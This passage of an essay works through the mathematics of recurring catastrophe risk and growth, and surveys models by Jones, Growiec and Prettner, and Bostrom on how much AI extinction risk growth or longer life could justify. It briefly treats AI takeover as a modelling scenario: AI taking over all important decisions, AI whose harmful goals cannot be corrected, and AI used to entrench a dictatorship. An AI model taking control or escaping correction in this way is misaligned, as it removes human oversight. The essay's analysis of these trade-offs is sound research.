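| Earthquakes | 3 | 1.0% | 0.03 |
| All seven | | | 1.20 |

Martin and Pindyck assume growth of 2% a year without catastrophes. With logarithmic utility, 0.8% is left after subtracting the effect of catastrophes, so expected utility keeps rising. Logarithmic utility means that an extra unit of consumption loses 1% of its value for each 1% rise in consumption. Martin and Pindyck also consider a case in which it loses 4%, which gives the worst outcomes much more weight. On their figures, the catastrophes are then equivalent to losing about 2.2% growth a year, so expected utility falls even though consumption in a typical future still rises.

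A 20% cut in consumption reduces logarithmic utility by the same amount in a rich society as in a poor one. Steady growth adds a fixed amount each year, so it can offset such cuts. Extinction, by contrast, removes all utility, so a better-off society loses more. If extinction counts as zero, expected utility eventually falls at any steady growth rate, because logarithmic utility rises linearly while the chance of survival declines geometrically.

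In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) extended their work to deaths by treating them as equivalent to a cut in everyone's consumption. They valued a life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, based on studies of how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death or accept to take one. In one of their cases, a plague that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

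The same formula puts Parfit's smaller war at 87.4% and his larger one at 87.5%. It measures the loss to the people who die and leaves out their descendants, who account for nearly all the difference Parfit saw. Martin and Pindyck also warn that values based on small risks do not show what people would pay to avoid certain death.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, but "potential" is hard to define when a catastrophe leaves some chance of recovery. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it. Strictly speaking, even extinction might not destroy any, since a freak quantum fluctuation could bring humanity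 back.

Potential could also mean what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. Greaves rejects this reading too, since a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because people will not act that way. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, and prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value. She measures that share on a scale where immediate, painless extinction has zero value. She deliberately leaves the threshold for a "large" share vague, and finds both 50% and 90% reasonable.

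If life under the dictatorship is worth nothing, the takeover destroys 99% of expected value and easily qualifies. If the regime instead had a 1% chance of being overthrown each century, it would have a 63% chance of falling within 100 centuries. If a new dictatorship also had a 1% chance of arising each century, expected utility would settle at half its normal level.

In another of Greaves's cases, people living under a dictatorship reasonably hope to overthrow it, but its rulers have secretly used AI to make their power permanent. In the two-state model, people believe that q is positive when it is zero. Learning the truth would drastically lower their estimate of the future's value without making the future any worse. Greaves wants the takeover to count as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it, so her definition depends on what an event would cause rather than on what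 people would learn from it.

She adds the word "permanent" because of a third, deliberately unrealistic case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom suffer terribly and leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The total loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, but the expected utility of every century after 2200 is unchanged.

A permanent loss can also be too small to meet Greaves's threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century by forming a strong world government. Its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would choose the world government, even though it would reduce the future's value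 by 5% to avoid an expected loss of 1%.

A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* doubts that losses this mild are typical. The commenter thinks most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, most of them would meet even the 90% threshold.

The choice about world government also depends on the risk being confined to one century. If the 1% risk returned every century and the government removed it each time, expected utility in each century would be higher with the government from the sixth century onwards, and the cumulative total would be higher after ten centuries. This is because the recurring risk compounds while the 5% loss stays the same size.

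## How fast utility must rise to break even

A recurring risk compounds, so an improvement can keep up with it for ever only if it compounds too. Suppose u grows by a proportion g each period for as long as the world survives. From one period to the next, the survival probability changes by a factor of 1 − r and the utility of a surviving period by a factor of 1 + g. Expected utility therefore changes by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − r), and it stays level when

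(1 + g)(1 − r) = 1.

Solving for g gives break-even growth:

g = 1/(1 − r) − 1 = r/(1 − r).

At the opening example's 10% risk, utility must grow by 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%, per period to break even. If life is worth 100 in the first period, it must be worth 111.1 in the second and 123.5 in the third. The expected utilities are 90% of 100, 81% of 111.1 and 72.9% of 123.5, which all come to 90.

A 10% risk of catastrophe lowers expected utility from 100 to 90, and 10% growth then raises it only to 99. To break even, utility must grow by a fraction equal to the odds of catastrophe, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the risk is one in six, the odds are one to five, so utility must grow by a fifth. If the risk is one in two, the odds are even, so utility must double.

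| Risk per period | Break-even growth per period | The same growth per year, if a period is a century | Utility needed after ten periods of growth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.01% | 1.11 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.11% | 2.87 |
| 1/6 | 20% | 0.18% | 6.19 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.70% | 1,024 |

The last column is 1 divided by the chance of surviving ten periods. At a 50% risk per period, that chance is 1 in 1,024, so life for the survivors must be 1,024 times as good to break even.

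To break even, utility must grow by 20% a century, which is only about 0.18% a year. Income must grow faster than that if extra money is worth less to people who already have more, as Bernoulli thought.

In continuous time, expected utility changes at utility's growth rate minus the risk rate, so it breaks even when the two rates are equal.

### What it means to offset a risk

Break-even growth keeps the next period's expected utility from falling. Someone who cares about the whole future may want to know instead what growth does to total expected utility. If u is the utility of the first period, the total is

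S = u(1 − r)/(1 − (1 + g)(1 − r)),

provided that g is below break-even. At or above break-even, the total grows without limit as more periods are added up. With u at 100 and a 10% risk, the formula gives these totals:

| Growth of utility per period | Change in expected utility per period | Total expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | 900 |
| 5% | −5.5% | 1,636 |
| 10% | −1% | 9,000 |
| 11% | −0.1% | 90,000 |
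| 11.1% (break-even) | 0 | no limit |

Growth of 10% is too slow to break even from one period to the next, but it makes the total ten times as large as it would be without growth. A decision-maker who compares totals can therefore value growth highly even below the break-even rate.

When risk and growth are both constant, the total is infinite if and only if expected utility does not fall from one period to the next. With irregular growth, the total can be infinite even if expected utility falls every period. For example, if expected utility in period n is 90/n (90, 45, 30, 22.5 and so on), the total eventually exceeds any finite number.

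*Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious* (Ng, 1991) shows that if total utility is infinite, even a minute increase in the risk of extinction would outweigh any finite benefit, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. People would have to refuse everything that might endanger human survival, which is what Ng means by extreme caution. Caring less about future generations would make no difference, since a hundredth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

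Comparing totals is a poor guide when they have no limit, because finite gains can still matter. Ng thinks it would clearly be worth a small sacrifice to make the next three generations much better off, even though an infinite total would stay infinite either way.

Many practical choices involve a single risk and a single lasting improvement. Suppose a new technology has a probability p of ending everything when people first use it, and otherwise makes life permanently better. The gain makes up for the risk if it multiplies utility by at least 1/(1 − p). If the risk is one in six, a single improvement that makes life 1.2 times as good is enough. If the same gamble recurred every century, life would have to become 1.2 times as good every century.

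A technology might instead raise the risk in every later period. Total expected utility is 99u at a constant 1% risk and 49u at 2%. To offset this increase of one percentage point, utility must be 99/49, or about 2.02, times as high in every period.

Adding a percentage point of risk lowers expected utility less in a world that is already dangerous. Raising r from 10% to 11% cuts the total from 9u to about 8.1u, which an 11% increase in u would offset. In a world with no risk and an endless future, no finite increase in u could make up for adding a permanent 1% risk.

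If the quality of life doubles but the risk of catastrophe per period rises from 1% to 2%, total expected utility stays the same but arrives earlier. Expected utility is higher in each of the first 69 periods than it would have been without the change, and lower in every period after that. Someone who judges only by the total will be indifferent to the exchange, but someone who thinks later periods should not lose out will reject it.

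### When the aftermath is not worth zero

Let d be the utility of every period after the catastrophe. An intact world, now worth u, will be worth u plus some gain x next period if it survives, and d if it does not. Expected utility next period equals today's if

(1 − r)(u + x) + rd = u,

so the required gain is

x = r(u − d)/(1 − r).

When d is zero, this is the break-even growth in units of utility instead of as a percentage. With u at 100 and a 10% risk, the required gain depends on the aftermath as follows.

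| Utility after the catastrophe (d) | Required gain in the next period |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 11.1 |
| −50 | 16.7 |
| −900 | 111.1 |

In every row, the margin between ordinary life and the aftermath must grow by 11.1%. In the earlier example of a tyranny worth −50, the margin must rise from 150 to 166.7 and then 185.2, so the value of life must rise from 100 to 116.7 and then 135.2, gains of 16.7% and 15.9%. As life improves, the fixed harm of the tyranny shrinks in comparison, and the required percentage gain approaches 11.1%.

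If the aftermath is worse than nothing and life does not improve, expected utility falls towards the aftermath's utility, d, rather than zero. In period t it is d + (u − d)(1 − r)^t. With the tyranny at −50, it drops below zero in the 11th period, even though life in an intact world is still worth 100.

Over an endless future, the total is then minus infinity. The same is true of a much milder tyranny and a much smaller risk, as long as the tyranny is worse than nothing and lasts forever. Taken literally, the calculation ranks immediate extinction, which scores zero, above a good life with any constant risk of endless misery.

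That conclusion depends on the tyranny never ending. If it had a 10% chance of ending in extinction after each period, it would last ten periods on average and reduce total utility by 500 units. The periods before it would add an expected 900 units, for an expected total of 400. Anyone who assigns a negative d therefore has to consider how long the bad state could last as well as how bad it would be.

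### Steady growth that is slower than exponential

Expected utility can fall even in a society that never stops improving. Suppose utility rises by the same amount each period, so that it is 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and 100 in the hundredth. The percentage gain keeps shrinking, from 100% after the first period to 1% after the hundredth and 0.1% after the thousandth. Once it drops below the break-even growth rate, expected utility falls and never recovers.

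The same is true if utility grows as any fixed power of time. If utility in period t is t^k, then expected utility is

t^k(1 − r)^t.

If utility grows as t^k, its growth rate is about k/t per period, which matches the per-period risk r when t is near k/r. Expected utility peaks near that point, and the exact peak is at t = −k/ln(1 − r). At a 1% risk, the peak is near period 100 for linear growth (k = 1) and near period 300 for cubic growth (k = 3).

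This table compares the expected utility of four paths at a 1% risk per period. On the exponential paths, utility in period t is (1 + g)^t.

| Period | Linear growth (t) | Cubic growth (t³) | Exponential growth at break-even (1.01%) | Exponential growth at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 366,000 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 14.7 | 1.3 million | 1 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 43,000 | 1 | 17,000 |
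| 2,000 | 0.000004 | 15 | 1 | 300 million |

Cubic growth stays ahead of 2% exponential growth until period 1,055. The comparison favors cubic growth, which multiplies utility by eight between the first period and the second. Even so, knowing that exponential growth eventually wins doesn't help much in judging which path is better over a few hundred periods.

Slower growth can also make the total very large, but not infinite. At a 1% risk, the total is 99 if utility stays at 1, 9,900 if it grows linearly and about 588 million if it grows cubically. Cubic growth also puts more of the total in the distant future. Half of the total comes from about the first 365 periods, compared with the first 69 when utility is constant.

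### Whether more people could supply the growth

Growth in u can come from either of the two parts into which Sittler splits it, the number of people and the average value of their lives. If the population grows by a proportion n per period and the average value of a life by a proportion a, expected utility stays level when

(1 − r)(1 + n)(1 + a) = 1.

If the risk of catastrophe is one in six per century, 10% more people with lives 9.1% better would be enough to break even each century. If the average life didn't improve, the population would have to grow by 20%.

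Sittler points out that the population has recently grown more than fast enough to break even. Even at a risk of 50% per century, it would only need to double each century, and it more than tripled over the last one. At a risk of 10% per century, it would need to grow by about 11% each century. Fifteen centuries of such growth would multiply the population by 4.9, to about 40 billion people, which he thinks the Earth alone might be able to support.

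The latest population growth would still be fast enough to break even if it lasted. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses United Nations figures, puts the world population at 8.25 billion in October 2025, 0.8% more than a year earlier. A century of 0.8% growth would multiply the population by 2.2 and offset a 55% risk of catastrophe over that period. But the growth rate has already fallen from about 1.2% at the start of the 2000s, and demographers expect it to turn negative.

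The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will probably rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 24% rise between 2024 and 2100 would just offset Ord's one-in-six risk, even if people's lives got no better. Population growth would not offset the same risk again after 2100, because the population would already be falling.

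Newer work suggests an earlier peak. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, judge that births worldwide have probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population stable in the long run. Their model has the population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). A rise from 8.25 billion to 9 billion is only 9%, which would offset a total risk of about one in twelve.

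After world population peaks, its decline may add to the problem. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In his central scenario, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion, or by 35% per century. If each century also carries a one-in-six risk of unrecoverable catastrophe, the average value of a life would have to rise by 85% per century to keep total expected utility level.

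KC's scenarios for world population in 2300 range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion, depending mostly on how many children people have. In the central scenario, women have an average of 1.75 children in the long run. The break-even calculation doesn't explain why a higher risk of extinction would lead people to have more children.

Whether this matters depends on whether total or average utility counts. On the total view, an extra person adds utility if their life is worth living, even if it is worse than average. On the average view, an extra person with an average life adds nothing, and one with a worse life lowers the average.

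Growiec and Prettner cover the range between these views with a parameter θ, which is 1 for the total view and 0 for the average view. In their model a population that grows by n per period raises utility by a factor of (1 + n)^θ. If lives get no better, the population must satisfy

(1 − r)(1 + n)^θ = 1.

If the risk is one in six per century, the population must grow by 20% a century to break even when θ is 1, and by 44% when θ is a half. When θ is 0, only better lives can offset the risk.

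If the population shrinks instead of growing, expected utility falls more on the total view than on the average view. On the total view, KC's central scenario combined with a one-in-six risk cuts expected utility by 46% per century. On the average view, the cut is only the 17% that comes from the risk, as long as the smaller population lives equally well.

### How long exponential growth could last

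Ng raised the question of limits because growth far exceeded the risk of extinction when he wrote in 1991. The population was growing by more than 1% a year, and he put the risk at about 0.01% a year. If both rates had continued forever, expected welfare would have been infinite.

He then calculated that after 20,000 years of 1% growth, the population would be about 2.7 × 10^86 times as large. People's bodies alone would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light years, the farthest anyone could have travelled. In another 20,000 years, people could reach eight times as much matter, but the population would have grown by another factor of 2.7 × 10^86.

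Growth at a lower rate reaches the same obstacle later. The volume of a settled region whose edge moves outwards at a constant speed grows with the cube of time, so Sittler takes cubic growth as the best humanity can hope for in the long run. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also uses cubic growth in his model of the far future. With cubic growth, any constant risk eventually makes expected utility decline, and the total is finite.

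*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives formulas for when growing energy use would meet a series of physical limits, starting from present use of 633 exajoules a year. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 8,600 times that much energy, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times present use. Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit on Earth, because the energy would end up as waste heat and could eventually heat the surface to the boiling point of water.

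Growth beyond the Sun's energy output depends on reaching other stars. If energy use grows at a yearly rate i, the radius of the settled sphere must grow at i/3, because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius. The edge of the sphere would have to move faster than light once the radius passed 3/i light years. If utility rises in proportion to energy use, these formulas give the following limits on break-even growth.

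| Risk per century | Years until energy use equals the sunlight reaching Earth | Years until it equals the Sun's whole output | Radius at which growth would outrun light (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 304,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 8,600 | 29,000 | 2,800 |
| 1/6 | 5,000 | 17,000 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 1,300 | 4,400 | 430 |

A higher risk requires faster growth to break even, so growth reaches any limit sooner. But growth can add a lot of expected utility even if it eventually stops. Suppose the risk is one in six per century and utility grows by 20% a century for 50 centuries, until energy use roughly matches the sunlight reaching Earth, and then stays constant. Total expected utility is about 46 times the utility of the first century, compared with 5 times without growth.

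Some writers have argued that reaching such limits would itself be dangerous. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes Colin McInnes's "light cage limit". McInnes argued in 2002 that a civilisation whose growth required faster-than-light expansion would either collapse into extinction or agree to limit its growth. If he is right about collapse, r would rise just as growth ran out. Sittler notes, however, that settlements around many stars could make the future safer, since a local disaster would no longer destroy everything. In either case, the risk would not stay constant.

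Cubic growth also ends eventually. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the accelerating expansion of space puts everything more than 16.5 billion light years away permanently out of reach, even for a signal sent today at the speed of light. Less than 5% of the galaxies now visible are close enough to reach. Ord cautions that these distances would change if the standard model of cosmic expansion turned out to be wrong.

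The edge of the reachable universe hardly matters at the risks discussed so far. At a risk of 1% per century, expected utility under cubic growth peaks after about 30,000 years, when settlers could have crossed only part of the Galaxy. For the peak to come 16.5 billion years from now, the risk would have to be about one in 5.5 billion per year.

All these limits concern matter and energy, and utility might grow without more of either. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large, while the Galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. At 0.18% a year, the same increase would take about 89,000 years. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reports that some readers objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using ever more resources.

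Ng had already considered this possibility and thought it could only postpone the end of growth. A human brain can feel only so much happiness, however good a person's circumstances become. Genetic engineering might raise that limit a hundredfold, a millionfold or even a trillionfold, but he expects that a greater capacity for happiness would eventually need a larger brain, and then the limits on matter would apply again.

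Even a trillionfold increase in utility would offset the risk for only a limited time. At a risk of one in six per century, utility growing at the break-even rate would reach that level in about 15,000 years. At the risk of 0.01% a year that Ng considered realistic, it would take about 276,000 years.

His argument is strongest if utility measures how happy people feel, because feelings depend on brains, which are made of matter. It is weaker if utility measures how strongly people prefer one life to another, because physics does not determine how much better a preferred life can be. Someone who thinks utility can grow exponentially forever needs the second kind of measure, and a reason to think people's preferences would strengthen fast enough to offset the risk.

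## How much economic growth it takes, and what risk it could justify

Economists have a measure of utility based on what people prefer. Studies of small risks of death, like those Martin and Pindyck used, let them infer what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. We can use that comparison to convert a required growth rate of utility into a required growth rate of the economy.

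L is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts it at about 6 in the United States. A typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, while consumption per person is around $40,000 a year.

A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because L is calculated by valuing every dollar of consumption the same as the last dollar spent, which buys the least important things. Someone who loses 1% of their consumption eats out less often, but losing all of it is more than 100 times as bad because they starve.

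If L is 6, a year's consumption at that price is worth a sixth of a year of life, so 1% more consumption raises the year's utility by a sixth of 1%. In general, when consumption grows by h, utility grows by about h/L. For small yearly risks, break-even growth of utility is almost the same as r. Economic growth therefore makes up for the risk as long as

h ≥ r × L.

If L is 6, offsetting a 1% yearly risk takes growth of 6% a year, and offsetting a 2% risk takes 12%. Ord's risk estimate of one in six per century, or 0.18% a year, would take 1.1%. American consumption has long grown at roughly 2% a year, which would offset a yearly risk of 0.33%, or 28% per century.

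### Why the required growth rises with income

The condition holds only for today's L, and L increases as people get richer. Extra money is worth less to richer people, as Bernoulli observed (diminishing marginal utility), and a year of life becomes more pleasant. A richer person would therefore give up more dollars for the same year, and usually a larger multiple of their consumption.

How fast L rises depends on risk aversion, which is the percentage by which an extra unit of consumption loses value when consumption rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1. If c is consumption, today's consumption is 1 and L is 6 today, Jones's formulas become:

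| Risk aversion | Utility | Value of a year of life (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 + ln c |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 |

When consumption doubles, L rises to 6.7 in the first row, 13 in the second and 25.5 in the third. Consumption must then grow by that same percentage each year to offset a 1% yearly risk. A society with a risk aversion of 2 needs yearly growth of 6% at first, 13% once it is twice as rich and 27% once it is four times as rich.

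Steady growth of 2% a year therefore offsets Ord's one-in-six risk only temporarily. Expected utility rises for about 250 years at a risk aversion of 1, for 27 years at 2, and for 14 years at 3. It then falls, even though survivors keep getting richer.

The same formulas imply that people in one society will disagree about which risks are worth taking. Suppose a technology would raise everyone's consumption by 10% a year, and everyone has a risk aversion of 2. Someone with average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%. Someone with half the average, whose L is 2.5, would accept up to 4%, while someone with twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

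### When to stop a dangerous boom

Jones applies the condition to an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might cause human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run it. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant forever if humanity survives.

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as L is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, this ratio is 10. L starts at 6, so society should run the technology until L reaches 10 and then stop.

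| Risk aversion | Best number of years | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times as rich. This gamble raises expected utility by only 12%, because utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, and a 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7.

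If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. L is already higher than that, so people should stop at once in every row of the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in a technology like this. With logarithmic utility, that difference determines whether people should use the technology for 40 years or not at all.

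A lower yearly risk can lead to a higher chance of extinction, because the technology is then worth using for longer. With logarithmic utility and a risk of 0.5% a year, it is best to stop using it after 140 years. By then the cumulative risk is 50% and consumption is 1.2 million times today's, which is so far outside anyone's experience that few people would trust the utility formula there.

### The utility ceiling

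With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is 6 today, and it rises with consumption toward a ceiling of 7 but never reaches it. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, halfway to the ceiling, and multiplying consumption by 100 raises it to 6.99.

The ceiling limits what any amount of wealth can justify. Suppose a technology either kills everyone, with probability p, or gives the survivors unlimited consumption. Compared with today's life continuing unchanged, the gamble is worth taking only if

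(1 − p) × 7 ≥ 6,

so p can be at most one in seven. With a risk aversion of 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is one in thirteen.

A recurring risk gradually uses up the same room for improvement. If the risk is one in six per century, utility must rise from 6 to 7 in about 85 years to offset it. The economic growth this requires looks modest for decades and then becomes impossible.

| Years from now | Utility needed | Consumption needed (today = 1) | Growth needed per year at that point |
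|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 6.45 | 1.8 | 2.2% |
| 60 | 6.69 | 3.3 | 4.0% |
| 80 | 6.94 | 17 | 22% |
| 84 | 6.993 | 143 | 180% |

Utility has a ceiling if risk aversion is above 1. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but steady economic growth raises utility only linearly, which is too slow to offset a constant risk for ever. Steady growth can do that only if risk aversion is below 1. At 0.7, for example, L falls from 6 towards 3.3 as people get richer, so growth of 6% a year would offset a 1% risk by a growing margin.

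Jones prefers values of risk aversion above 1, partly because at 1 or below, society should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for unlimited consumption, which he finds unappealing. That is a reason to doubt the formula, though it isn't evidence about how people value consumption. Most measurements of individual risk aversion are above 1, but they come from people choosing between ordinary incomes, so they cannot show whether the utility of consumption has a ceiling, or how high it is, for people a thousand times richer.

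### Longer lives as compensation

A dangerous technology might lengthen lives as well as raise consumption. In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts advanced AI. If society survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or immediately becomes unlimited. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

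| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For a risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption now justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of the one in seven found above. This is because consumption would have grown by 2% a year without AI, which would have delivered half of the possible gain anyway.

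Longer lives make a much bigger difference because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk. Both change the chance of being alive, so diminishing marginal utility doesn't shrink the benefit. In his model, discounting and births together lower the weight of each successive year by 1%, and deaths lower it by another 1%. A constant yearly utility then adds up to 1/0.02, or 50 years' worth. Halving the death rate raises the total to 1/0.015, or about 67 years' worth. That improvement alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, however rich people already are.

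Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive, so part of this benefit comes from a larger population. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. If the measure were average utility instead, longer lives alone would not justify any risk of extinction.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk when the only gain is consumption, but raises it when people also live longer. Lowering Jones's discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, so that births outweigh impatience, reduces the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. With longer lives included, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Most of that rise comes from permanently faster population growth. In a variant where the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles, the acceptable risk is at most 50%.

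Jones also warns that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all of these limits.

### Tolerated risks in a wider range of cases

Jones's second model has one moment of danger. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that come later or build up over time. P(doom) is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similar disaster. In their model, a planner who wants the best for humanity chooses between two worlds. In one, humans stay in control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with no risk from AI. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and growth accelerates to between 5% and 40% a year.

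They repeat the comparison for risk aversions from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would choose the AI world only within these limits:

| Risk aversion | Highest immediate risk of extinction | Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain | Highest yearly risk, if risk rises with consumption towards a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
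| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic. In another of their cases with that value, the AI has a 0.003% chance of killing everyone immediately, and might also turn out 50 years later to have harmful goals that nobody can correct. The planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of the later disaster. If the yearly risk instead rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never chooses AI.

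The sharp drop between the second row and the third has less to do with growth than with the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which people can survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If people consume $40,000 a year, as in Jones's example, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. This makes a year of life extremely valuable at higher risk aversions. The last column below repeats the calculation with Jones's L of 6.

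| Risk aversion | L implied by Growiec and Prettner's figures | Highest immediate risk on their figures | Highest immediate risk if L is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

An L of 430 means that people would give up 430 years of consumption for one more year of life, far more than their behaviour towards small risks suggests. With L at 6, the limit of 16% falls within the 10–25% range of p(doom) estimates that Growiec and Prettner report from several heads of AI companies, so whether the gamble is worth taking would depend on whose estimate is right. Growiec and Prettner's finding of near-zero tolerance is therefore much less robust than their range of cases suggests, because every case uses the same starting level of consumption.

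That starting level also affects the last column of Growiec and Prettner's first table. They intend the risk to build up as people consume more, but because consumption starts at 47,000 times the minimum, the risk starts at about 90% of its limit. The column therefore shows roughly how much constant yearly risk growth could justify. With logarithmic utility, even 30% growth a year justifies a yearly risk of less than 2%.

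They also find that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk, because most of the benefits of growth come later. Their figures support this for logarithmic utility, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. But at a risk aversion of 1.5, lowering the discount rate reduces it from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility then has a ceiling that even slow growth eventually approaches, so a patient planner gains little from faster growth and has a long future to lose.

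Growiec and Prettner then ask how much consumption a planner would give up to make AI safe. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% immediate risk of extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year multiplies by eight in seven years, so this sacrifice would in effect delay the same prosperity by seven years.

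### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Growiec and Prettner compare AI with a future that has no end, but everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the standpoint of these existing people. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

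In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that p can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would still be 33%.

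The relevant risk is each person's own risk of death, which starts at 2.5% a year and falls by a factor of 35 if the launch succeeds. The calculation takes Jones's point about longer lives to its extreme and leaves out births.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for delaying the launch while researchers make the AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of disaster, but people die in the meantime. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, existing people do best by launching when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would add about 27 years to average life expectancy, but deaths during that year would subtract the same amount.

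He then adds a 3% discount rate, a doubling in quality of life after a successful launch, and diminishing value for extra years of life. The table adds these one at a time. The first column of figures follows from his formulas, and the other three give the best delay if the risk starts at 50%.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if risk falls by 1% a year | Best delay if risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls by 50% a year |
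|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also worth less | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting alone reduces the limit from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. When safety work progresses quickly, the delays vary less, and waiting is clearly worthwhile, but a few years are enough. When progress is very slow, waiting does little good, so the longest delays come from slow progress combined with a high initial risk.

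Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until one exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails.

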